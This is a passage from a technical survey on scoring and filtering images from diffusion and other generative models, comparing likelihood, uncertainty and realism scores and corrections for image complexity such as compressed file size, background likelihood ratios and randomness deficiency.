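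*BayesDiff* notes that the images with high uncertainty have cluttered elements, and treats this as consistent with their low precision. Jazbec and colleagues saw the same pattern but interpreted it differently. In their samples, the images with high uncertainty mostly had cluttered backgrounds, while those with low uncertainty mostly had clear ones. A rather good picture of a dog was among the most uncertain images, and some of the least uncertain had noticeable artefacts. Selecting images for low uncertainty can therefore favour simple images over good ones, much as selecting by likelihood does.

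Another pixel-based score, aleatoric uncertainty, measures how much the network's output changes when its input is slightly disturbed.

The score that Jazbec and colleagues proposed, generative uncertainty, looks at content instead of pixels. It starts from the same distribution over last-layer weights as BayesDiff, but draws only five sets of weights and uses each one for a whole image. All five images start from the same noise as the original. The program passes them through CLIP and measures the variance vⱼ of each CLIP feature across the versions. The score is the entropy of a Gaussian with these variances:

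uncertainty = ½ · Σⱼ ln[2πe · (vⱼ + σ²)]

where σ² is a small constant. If all five versions show the same recognizable thing, the score is low. If small changes to the weights turn the picture into something else, the score is high. The most uncertain images had many artefacts, and it was often hard to tell what they depicted. The least uncertain looked like textbook examples of their class.

The choice of feature space seems to matter more than the treatment of the weights. When Jazbec and colleagues measured the variance of pixels instead of CLIP features and left the rest of the method unchanged, the score again sorted images by their backgrounds. They judged this by eye and reported no FID for this variant.

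The realism and rarity scores require a set of real images. For both, Jazbec and colleagues computed Inception features for 50,000 ImageNet training images and drew a sphere around each one, as in the calculation of precision. The realism of a generated image g is

realism(g) = largest value, over real images r, of (radius of r's sphere) / (distance from g to r)

A value above 1 means g lies inside at least one sphere. Rarity is the radius of the smallest sphere that contains g. Small spheres occur where real images are close together, so low rarity means an image resembles many real ones. Images outside every sphere have no rarity score, and the researchers set theirs to infinity, which ranked them first for removal.

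The table shows the results on ADM. The last column, calculated from precision as before, gives the share of discarded images that lay in the region occupied by real images. Discarding images at random would give 59%, and discarding only images outside the region would give 0%.

| Score used to filter | FID | Precision | Recall | Discarded images in the real region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 11.31 | 58.90 | 70.68 | 59% |
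| Likelihood | 11.86 | 58.23 | 70.45 | 62% |
| BayesDiff | 11.20 | 58.80 | 70.62 | 59% |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 11.39 | 58.82 | 70.70 | 59% |
| Generative uncertainty | 10.14 | 61.26 | 69.60 | 47% |
| Rarity | 10.09 | 64.99 | 67.73 | 28% |
| Realism | 9.76 | 67.95 | 66.32 | 14% |

Discarding a sixth of the images can therefore improve FID and precision considerably if the score is informative. The two pixel-based uncertainty scores made almost no difference, and selecting by likelihood gave the worst FID and precision of all.

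Realism and rarity do well partly because they resemble the metrics used to judge them. FID also uses Inception features, and precision also depends on whether a generated image falls inside a sphere around a real one. The highest precision any filter could reach by discarding 2,000 of these images is about 70.7%. Realism came close, as expected, because it measures nearly the same thing as precision. Generative uncertainty has less of this advantage because it uses CLIP features and no reference images.

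The gains also cost variety. Realism lowered recall by more than four percentage points and generative uncertainty by about one.

Jazbec and colleagues repeated the comparison, without the likelihood filter, on UViT, a diffusion model of 256×256 images. Generative uncertainty had the best FID of any single score, at 7.89, against 8.24 for realism and 9.46 for a random selection, but realism again had much higher precision. Combining generative uncertainty with realism, by ranking images on the sum of their places in the two lists, improved the FID to 7.60, whereas combining realism with rarity in the same way gave 8.26. Realism and rarity rank images in nearly opposite orders (a correlation of −0.85), so rarity adds little information to realism.

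Generative uncertainty takes more computation than the other scores. Generating an image takes 50 runs of the network, and scoring it takes another 250. With one extra version instead of five and 25 steps instead of 50, the FID on ADM was 10.36, still well below the 11.31 for a random selection.

### Later tests of the same idea

No one seems to have directly replicated the likelihood filter on images, but Lao Beyer and Karaman retested the uncertainty scores in 2026 with flow-matching models, which follow a learned velocity as rectified flows do. They generated 100,000 images per dataset, discarded up to half of them and computed FID, precision and recall from 50,000 of the remainder. On CIFAR-10 and two sizes of ImageNet, neither BayesDiff nor aleatoric uncertainty consistently predicted fidelity. Generative uncertainty did better, as it had in the original results.

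They also found that aleatoric uncertainty was often a misleading measure of image quality. Across small patches of CIFAR-10 samples, its correlation with distance from real images was −0.57, so patches with higher uncertainty tended to be more realistic.

Their own score suggests that a filter can work without CLIP. They trained the network to predict both the velocity and its likely error for each element of the image or its compressed code. They then averaged the predicted error over only the 10% of elements where it was highest, so that a large plain background would not lower the score of an image with a faulty subject. On ImageNet, discarding images with a high score improved both FID and precision. BPD, by contrast, averages over every pixel value, so an image with a badly drawn animal in front of a clear sky can have a low BPD because of the sky.

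The closest thing to a replication of the image experiment used molecules. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Molecular Diffusion Models*, Seij, Naesseth and colleagues (2026), a team that includes some of the same researchers, generated up to 20,000 molecules and kept the 10,000 with the highest likelihood or the lowest uncertainty. For small organic molecules from the QM9 dataset, likelihood weakly predicted quality. The correlation between negative log-likelihood and chemical stability was −0.15 for one model and −0.17 for another, so likelier molecules were somewhat more often stable. The uncertainty score had correlations of −0.28 and −0.33, and filtering by it gave better molecules than filtering by likelihood. For larger, drug-like molecules, neither filter helped noticeably.

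This result limits how far the image experiment generalizes. Background and surface texture take up most of an image's code, but a molecule has neither, so an atom in an impossible position may account for a noticeable part of the molecule's code. If so, likelihood fails as a filter for images because background and texture dominate their code, and it may still be useful for other kinds of data.

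### Likelihood in text-to-image models

A text-to-image model gives a likelihood to an image x for a particular prompt w. It might seem that this number should favour images that match the prompt, but Bayes' rule shows why the effect is small:

log p(x | w) = log p(x) + log[p(w | x) / p(w)]

The first term on the right is the image's likelihood without a prompt, which depends mainly on how plain the image is. The second measures how well the image and the prompt fit together. Since p(w | x) is at most 1, the second term cannot exceed −log p(w), the number of bits needed to encode the prompt. For a short caption this might be 100 bits. In the earlier example of flat and textured images, changing eight pixels from textured to flat raises the first term by about the same amount.

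Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues ran into this problem with Stable Diffusion in *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?* (2023). They gave the model a caption and ten similar photographs and chose the photograph with the smallest denoising error. The choice was right 11.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. One photograph was often easier to denoise than the others whatever the caption, so the method kept choosing it. They then subtracted the model's denoising error without a caption, which roughly removes the first term of the equation, and accuracy rose to 61.5%.

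Choosing among captions for a fixed photograph needed no such correction, because log p(x) is the same for every caption. Krojer and colleagues found that the uncorrected denoising error was right 69.8% of the time on this task, using the same collection. Their error weights all noise levels equally, which the likelihood bound does not. Under the bound, the advantage of plain photographs would probably be at least as large.

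Someone who generates several images from one prompt and keeps the most likely has the same problem that Krojer and colleagues had before their correction, and would mostly be choosing the plainest image. A difference between two losses may be more useful. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) subtracts a model's denoising loss on mismatched prompts from its loss on matching ones. This difference correlated strongly with the scores that the model's images received from networks that predict human preferences. The paper attributes this to people often preferring whichever image follows the prompt more closely. In one of its examples, the prompt asked for two portals, and people preferred an image with two portals to an image with one.

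Cross and Ragni (2024), in *What happens to diffusion model likelihood when your model is conditional?*, studied SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, and estimated its likelihood from the continuous flow instead of the bound. They found that the average likelihood of generated images rose with their quality. Increasing guidance strength from 0 to 7 lowered BPD (measured here on compressed codes) from −0.04 to −0.08, improved FID from 301 to 229, and raised a CLIP-based measure of how well images matched their prompts from 23.2 to 28.2. These are averages over sets of images, so they do not show that the likelier images within a set were better.

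Cross and Ragni used likelihood to match captions to images, and it mostly failed. For pictures of a single coloured shape, likelihood without guidance gave the right colour 12% of the time and the right shape 33% of the time, the rates expected from guessing. CLIP was right 63% of the time for colour and 67% for shape. On a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, likelihood gave the right object 86% of the time without guidance but 0% of the time at both guidance strengths tested.

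The test was small, since the accuracies for colour are all multiples of one eighth, and Cross and Ragni call their evidence introductory. Their result also seems to conflict with that of Krojer and colleagues, who succeeded in choosing captions, possibly because of random error. Krojer and colleagues used the same 250 draws of noise for every caption, so most of the error cancelled out. The flow-based likelihood also relies on random draws, and if these differed between captions, their error could easily hide a difference of a few dozen bits.

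Cross and Ragni found a similar split in a diffusion model that generates speech from text. As the model removed noise, likelihood rose (BPD fell from 2.79 to −0.08) and the voice became more like the intended speaker's. But the share of words a speech recognizer got wrong also rose, from 8% to 19%.

The best evidence for selecting images by likelihood comes from a model that predicts tokens instead of pixels. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (Gao, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses FlexTok, which encodes an image as a sequence of tokens ordered from general to specific. The first token, chosen from about 64,000, narrows the image to a kind of subject, such as plants, bags or furniture. An autoregressive model predicts the tokens from the prompt, and a separate decoder turns them into an image.

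Gao and colleagues generated images by beam search, which keeps the five most promising partial sequences, tries ten continuations of each and scores the results. They compared eight scores for choosing among the candidates, including the likelihood of the tokens. Every score, including likelihood, gave better results than the same model without a search. The test mainly measured whether the images followed prompts that specify objects and their properties. Among the single scores, ImageReward and HPSv2, two networks trained to predict human preferences, had the best average rank.

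The order of the tokens may explain why likelihood helped here. The early tokens describe what the image shows, and the decoder fills in much of the fine detail, which the token likelihood does not measure. A texture that would add thousands of bits to a pixel code therefore adds far fewer to the token code. The search also took only nine steps. Gao and colleagues warn that a search with enough computation can exploit weaknesses in the score that guides it, so a longer search for the most likely tokens might still end in overly simple images.

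## Attempts to correct likelihood for image complexity

Almost any compressor gives an image of clear sky a shorter code than an image of gravel. To correct for this, researchers measure each image's code length twice, once under the model and once under a reference that captures only general regularities, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels. The difference between the two lengths should depend less on texture and more on what the model has learned about its subject.

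### Subtracting the compressed file size

The correction that Serrà and colleagues proposed is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x)

where D is the number of pixel values and L(x) is the size of the losslessly compressed file in bits per dimension. A low score means that the model encodes the image in fewer bits than the compressor does, and a high score suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

This example adds a flat image of a kind the model has never seen to the earlier pair of images, one 90% flat and the other 90% textured. The compressed sizes and the new image's BPD are made up for illustration.

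| Image | BPD under the model | Compressed size | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, mostly flat | 2.03 | 2.50 | −0.47 |
| Familiar, mostly textured | 5.56 | 6.00 | −0.44 |
| Unfamiliar, mostly flat | 2.20 | 1.90 | +0.30 |

By likelihood alone, the unfamiliar image looks far more normal than the textured one. After the subtraction, the two familiar images score almost the same and the unfamiliar one stands out.

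The score is also a likelihood ratio between the trained model and the compressor, because a compressor's file sizes imply a probability for every image. If the two models are equally plausible beforehand, a score above zero means that the image is more likely to have come from the compressor's model than from the trained one.

Serrà and colleagues tested the score with models trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each dataset from the training images, with FLIF as the compressor.

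| Images scored | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
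| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction reverses the failure on simple images. It helps much less with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10, and it makes PixelCNN++ worse on TinyImageNet. The last row should be 0.5, because its images come from the same source as the training set. Glow's 0.618 suggests that part of its success on other datasets comes from recognizing its own training images.

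The result also depends on the compressor. For a Glow model trained on clothing, the AUROC for handwritten digits was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000, which is no better than guessing. Yet file sizes from all three compressors had nearly the same overall correlation with the model's likelihood. A compressor's file sizes can therefore track likelihood closely overall and still be too inaccurate to separate two particular datasets.

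*Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* later adapted the idea to test whether an image had been in the training set. Dividing the test statistic by the image's compressed size, raised to a fitted power, made training images much easier to identify. *The Signal in the Noise* retested the original subtraction with PNG and found that its own method, which does not use file sizes, detected unfamiliar images better in every comparison.

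### Likelihood ratios against a background model

A few months before Serrà and colleagues, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a second neural network in place of the compressor. They assumed that an image consists of a background and a subject, and that the likelihoods of the two multiply. If two models describe backgrounds equally well but only one knows the subject, the background cancels out of the ratio

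log p(x) − log p₀(x)

The background model p₀ has the same architecture but was trained on copies of the training images in which randomly chosen pixel values, typically 10% to 20% of them, were replaced with random ones. This destroys much of the subject's structure but preserves the image's general statistics.

In their PixelCNN++ trained on images of clothing, an image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels, which showed why a correction was necessary. Maps of each pixel's contribution showed that the likelihood depended mostly on the background and the ratio mostly on the subject. Using the ratio instead of the likelihood raised the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits from 0.089 to 0.994. For detecting house numbers with a model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.93.

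The method also worked on DNA, where the likelihood of a sequence depends heavily on its proportion of the bases G and C. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755 for detecting bacteria discovered after the training data were collected.

Unlike the correction based on file size, this one needs tuning. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of damage using other unfamiliar images, such as greyscale versions of CIFAR-10. The ratio does not measure quality either. Among real pictures of clothing, plain shirts and bags had the highest ratios. Striped dresses and sandals with high straps had the lowest, although the pictures had nothing wrong with them and only the designs were unusual.

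### Typicality tests

Another approach keeps the likelihood and changes what counts as normal. Because a model's samples rarely come from its regions of highest density, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* treats a likelihood that is too high as just as suspicious as one that is too low. For a batch of M images, the test calculates

| average of −log p(x) over the batch − H |

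where H is the model's entropy. It flags the batch if the result exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers drew 50 random batches of familiar images and took a value that about 99% of them stayed below.

With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten. With a Glow model trained on clothing images, it flagged 14% of batches of two handwritten digits and all batches of ten. Larger batches help because averaging over M images shrinks the random spread by a factor of √M, while the difference between the datasets stays the same.

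A single image does not have this advantage, because the log-likelihoods of ordinary photographs vary so widely that an unfamiliar image's can easily fall among them. Serrà and colleagues tried a single-image version, which measures how far an image's log-likelihood is from the average. With Glow, its AUROC was 0.845 for house numbers but only 0.458 for celebrity faces, worse than both guessing (0.5) and likelihood alone (0.621). The Signal in the Noise likewise found that a typicality test rated some celebrity faces as highly normal for a model trained on CIFAR-10.

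Even large batches do not help the test if two datasets have the same average likelihood. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave pictures of letters almost the same range of likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged about 1% of letter batches at every batch size from 2 to 25. For a Glow trained on celebrity faces, the average likelihood for CIFAR-10 images was closer to the estimated entropy than the average for unseen faces was.

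In theory, H should be estimated from the model's own samples, but the test usually worked better when H was estimated from the training images. With Glow trained on images of clothing, the test detected every batch of 25 letter images when H came from the training images, and none when it came from the model's samples.

### Realism as randomness deficiency

*What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) defines an image as realistic if it is a plausible sample from a distribution P, such as the distribution of photographs. It uses coin-toss counterexamples to argue that neither high probability nor typicality is the right basis for judging realism.

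The most probable sequence from a coin slightly biased towards heads, like the 60% coin earlier, is all heads, but anyone who saw a program print that sequence would suspect a bug. Counting the heads would catch this bug but miss others, such as strict alternation between heads and tails. Adding more checks does not solve the problem. Any particular sequence of N tosses has a probability of about 2⁻ᴺ, so checks that singled out every possible sequence would reject them all.

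Typicality fails even more clearly with a fair coin. Every sequence of flips has the same probability, so the typical set contains every sequence, including all heads. In less extreme cases, the typical set can still contain many unrealistic members. Widening its tolerance by one bit in total adds only one bit to each member's code but can double the number of members.

Theis's diagnosis is that both measures assume that the image came from P and then ask how probable it is. The useful question is how probable it is that the image came from P, and answering it requires comparing P with other possible sources. The proposed measure, called a universal critic, is

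U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Information theorists call U the randomness deficiency. A high value means that x has a much shorter description than a sample from P should have.

For any sequence of 3,072 fair coin tosses, −log₂ P(x) is 3,072 bits. A program that prints 3,072 heads might take 50 bits, so U for that sequence is about 3,000. A typical random sequence has no description much shorter than itself, so its U is close to zero.

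The critic can also detect unrealistic images at both ends of the likelihood range. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 encodes a uniform grey image in about 1,809 bits, but a program of perhaps 100 bits can print it, so U is about 1,700. The same model encodes random noise in about 48,500 bits, but storing the raw pixel values takes only 24,576 bits, so U is about 23,900.

No program can calculate K(x) for every image. Checking that a program is the shortest one that outputs x would mean running every shorter program, but some never stop, and there is no general method for identifying them. Compressing an image produces a description of it, but doesn't rule out a shorter one.

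Up to a constant, K(x) can also be written as

K(x) = −log₂ Σ πₙ Qₙ(x)

where the sum runs over every probability distribution that a program can compute, and the weights πₙ are larger for distributions with shorter descriptions. The universal critic is therefore a likelihood ratio between P and a mixture of all possible alternatives. Ren and colleagues' background model is a single alternative chosen by hand.

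### How close file size comes to the universal critic

Replacing K(x) with a compressed file size turns Theis's definition into Serrà and colleagues' score, apart from the division by D. Their score succeeds at detecting unfamiliar images, and Theis takes this as support for the definition.

Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025), in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*, make the connection exact. They define a critic for P as any score δ that satisfies

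Σ P(x) · 2^δ(x) ≤ 1

where the sum runs over all images. It follows that at most a share 2⁻ᵏ of the images from P can score k bits or more, so a score of 20 bits would occur by chance less than once in a million images. If f(x) is the length of a losslessly compressed file, then δ(x) = −log₂ P(x) − f(x) meets this condition, because the sum becomes Σ 2^−f(x), which cannot exceed 1 for any code that can be decoded without ambiguity. The file-size correction is therefore a valid statistical test with any such compressor, provided that P is the true distribution. A poor compressor makes the test miss more unrealistic images but does not cause false alarms.

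A critic can also look for one specific fault. Hamdi and colleagues' example measures the longest run of heads, which should be about 11 or 12 in 3,072 fair tosses. People who invent random sequences make their runs too short. The universal critic covers every computable test of this kind, up to a constant that depends on the test's complexity.

For photographs, however, U is better at flagging bad images than at making fine distinctions in quality. A good model of photographs takes millions of bits to describe, so the shortest program for one small image cannot include it and has to rely on simpler regularities. U can therefore be far below zero for a good photograph, and how far varies between photographs.

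The critic also rates a memorized training image as realistic. Theis considers this correct, since a person who saw only that image would find it realistic too. The critic has to score a batch of images to detect a generator that keeps repeating a few. As the batch grows, the critic's average score approaches the KL divergence between the generator and P. Hamdi and colleagues note that people are good at spotting faults in single images but barely able to see many differences between large collections.

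Theis describes universal critics as a guide for designing practical scores, not as scores to use directly. Universal critics would penalize statistical oddities that no person could see. It is also unknown whether a practical approximation would remain reliable when a program searches for images that score well.

Score distillation may already approximate a universal critic. It builds a 3D scene using a diffusion model trained on ordinary images, adjusting the scene until its rendered views have a high density under the model. Without guidance, this produced blurry scenes, and very strong guidance worked best. With strong guidance, the method in effect maximizes the density given the text prompt divided by the density without the prompt. Theis points out that the density without the prompt is a mixture over all possible prompts, so it resembles the critic's mixture of alternatives.

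### Trained discriminators as density ratios

A critic needs the distribution of real images, but in practice researchers use a trained model as P. This is a problem when they grade that model's own samples, because those samples do come from P. Suppose that a tenth of the samples show deformed hands. If a critic gave each of them k bits, the condition above would require 0.1 · 2ᵏ ≤ 1, so k could be at most 3.3. The score might still rank these images below the others, but strong evidence against them would have to come from real images or a better model.

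The discriminator of a GAN gets it by training on real and generated images together. If p is the density of real images and q the density of generated ones, the best possible discriminator outputs

d(x) = p(x) / [p(x) + q(x)] = σ(log p(x) − log q(x))

This is again a likelihood ratio, so the bits needed to encode gravel largely cancel out. Unlike the universal critic, a discriminator has to be retrained whenever the generator changes. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) uses a similar ratio, p divided by the average of p and q, to compare autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models with real data. Because this ratio is bounded, it is easier to estimate than p/q.

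A trained discriminator may be accurate only on images like those it was trained on. Ren and colleagues trained a classifier to tell pictures of clothing from damaged copies of them. In theory, its output should give the same ratio as their two generative models. But its AUROC for detecting handwritten digits was 0.455, against 0.994 for the ratio of the two models. The classifier could succeed in training just by spotting the damage, which is absent from clean digits.

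Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, build the discriminator out of the generative model itself. They start with two copies of a trained model, freeze one as a reference and use it to generate images. They then train the other copy so that

d(x) = σ(β · [log p(x) − log p_ref(x)])

is high for real images and low for generated ones. Training therefore raises the model's likelihood of real images relative to the reference and lowers its likelihood of the reference's samples. With β = 1 and unlimited capacity, the best solution is the true data distribution.

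In practice, log-likelihoods run into the thousands, where σ is almost flat and gives no useful training signal. Zheng and colleagues therefore use a β between 0.01 and 0.1. This changes the ideal solution to one proportional to

p_data(x) · [p_data(x) / p_ref(x)]^(1/β − 1)

which exaggerates the difference between the data and the reference, much as guidance exaggerates the difference between two models. For diffusion models, they estimate the log-ratio from the difference between the two networks' denoising errors on the same noisy image. After each round, the improved model becomes the new reference. A round takes less than 1% of the original training, though the best results took dozens of rounds for the diffusion models.

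The table shows FID without guidance. VAR is an autoregressive model that predicts image tokens.

| Model and dataset | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|
| EDM, CIFAR-10 without class labels | 1.97 | 1.38 |
| EDM, CIFAR-10 with class labels | 1.85 | 1.30 |
| EDM2-S, ImageNet 64×64 | 1.60 | 0.97 |
| EDM2-L, ImageNet 512×512 | 1.96 | 1.26 |
| VAR-d16, ImageNet 256×256 | 11.33 | 3.12 |
| VAR-d30, ImageNet 256×256 | 4.74 | 1.79 |

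The gains for VAR are smaller in normal use, because sampling usually avoids unlikely tokens, which already brings the FID of the original models down to 3.62 and 2.17. With guidance, the FID of VAR-d30 improved only from 1.92 to 1.73.

Continuing to train EDM on its ordinary diffusion loss did not improve FID, so the gain came from the new objective. But FID was the main measure of success, and Zheng and colleagues carried forward the best-performing version from each round, so they may have partly fitted the models to FID. Human ratings, or distances computed from other feature networks, would show how much of the gain is visible. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) has since adapted the objective to models that generate text.

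Direct Discriminative Optimization shows that a likelihood ratio can improve a generator, but does not test whether the ratio can identify the better of two finished images.

### Telling datasets apart and grading images

Serrà and colleagues, Ren and colleagues and the typicality researchers all tested whether their scores could distinguish one dataset of real images from another. Pictures of house numbers differ from pictures of animals in almost every respect, and nearly all the pictures in both datasets are good. Grading generated images requires a much finer distinction, such as between a good picture of a dog and a bad one.

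Detecting generated images is closer to this task. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) uses a lossless compressor based on a neural network, and compares an image's actual code length with the expected length under the network's predictions. Generated images usually have longer codes than expected, but sometimes much shorter ones. *PRADA* (2025) uses a ratio of token probabilities from autoregressive image generators. The ratio differs between real and generated images, but how it differs depends on the generator. A good detector should flag a flawless generated image as readily as a flawed one, so success at detection does not show that a score measures quality.

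Some studies have used likelihood to grade generated images without correcting it for image complexity. In a 2025 study by Jazbec and colleagues, keeping the most likely images worsened FID. *Controlling the Fidelity and Diversity of Deep Generative Models via Pseudo Density* (2024) used VQGAN, an autoregressive model of image tokens, and adjusted how often it kept likely or unlikely samples. More likely images tended to look more realistic, perhaps because tokens leave out much fine detail. But favouring unlikely images lowered precision (image quality) without raising recall (variety). Pseudo density, a score based on nearby real images, gave a better trade-off between the two.

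Recent work on choosing the best of several images mostly relies on networks trained to judge images. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) starts generating five images for each prompt, predicts early on their final ImageReward or text-matching scores, and finishes only the most promising one. On COCO, this slightly lowered the FID of two versions of Stable Diffusion 3, from 25.26 to 25.01 and from 23.72 to 23.64.

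No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether a complexity-corrected likelihood can grade generated images. A simple experiment could start with 12,000 images like those that Jazbec and colleagues generated. Researchers could subtract each image's FLIF file size from its code length under the model, keep the 10,000 images with the lowest scores and compare their FID with that of a random selection. Asking people to rate the kept and discarded images would show whether any difference in FID reflected quality.

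The correction would probably stop the filter from favouring plain images so strongly, but it might still miss most flaws. The sixth finger in the earlier example adds only about 20 bits to an image's code, while a compressor that is 1% less efficient on one 10,000-bit image than on another shifts the score by 100 bits.
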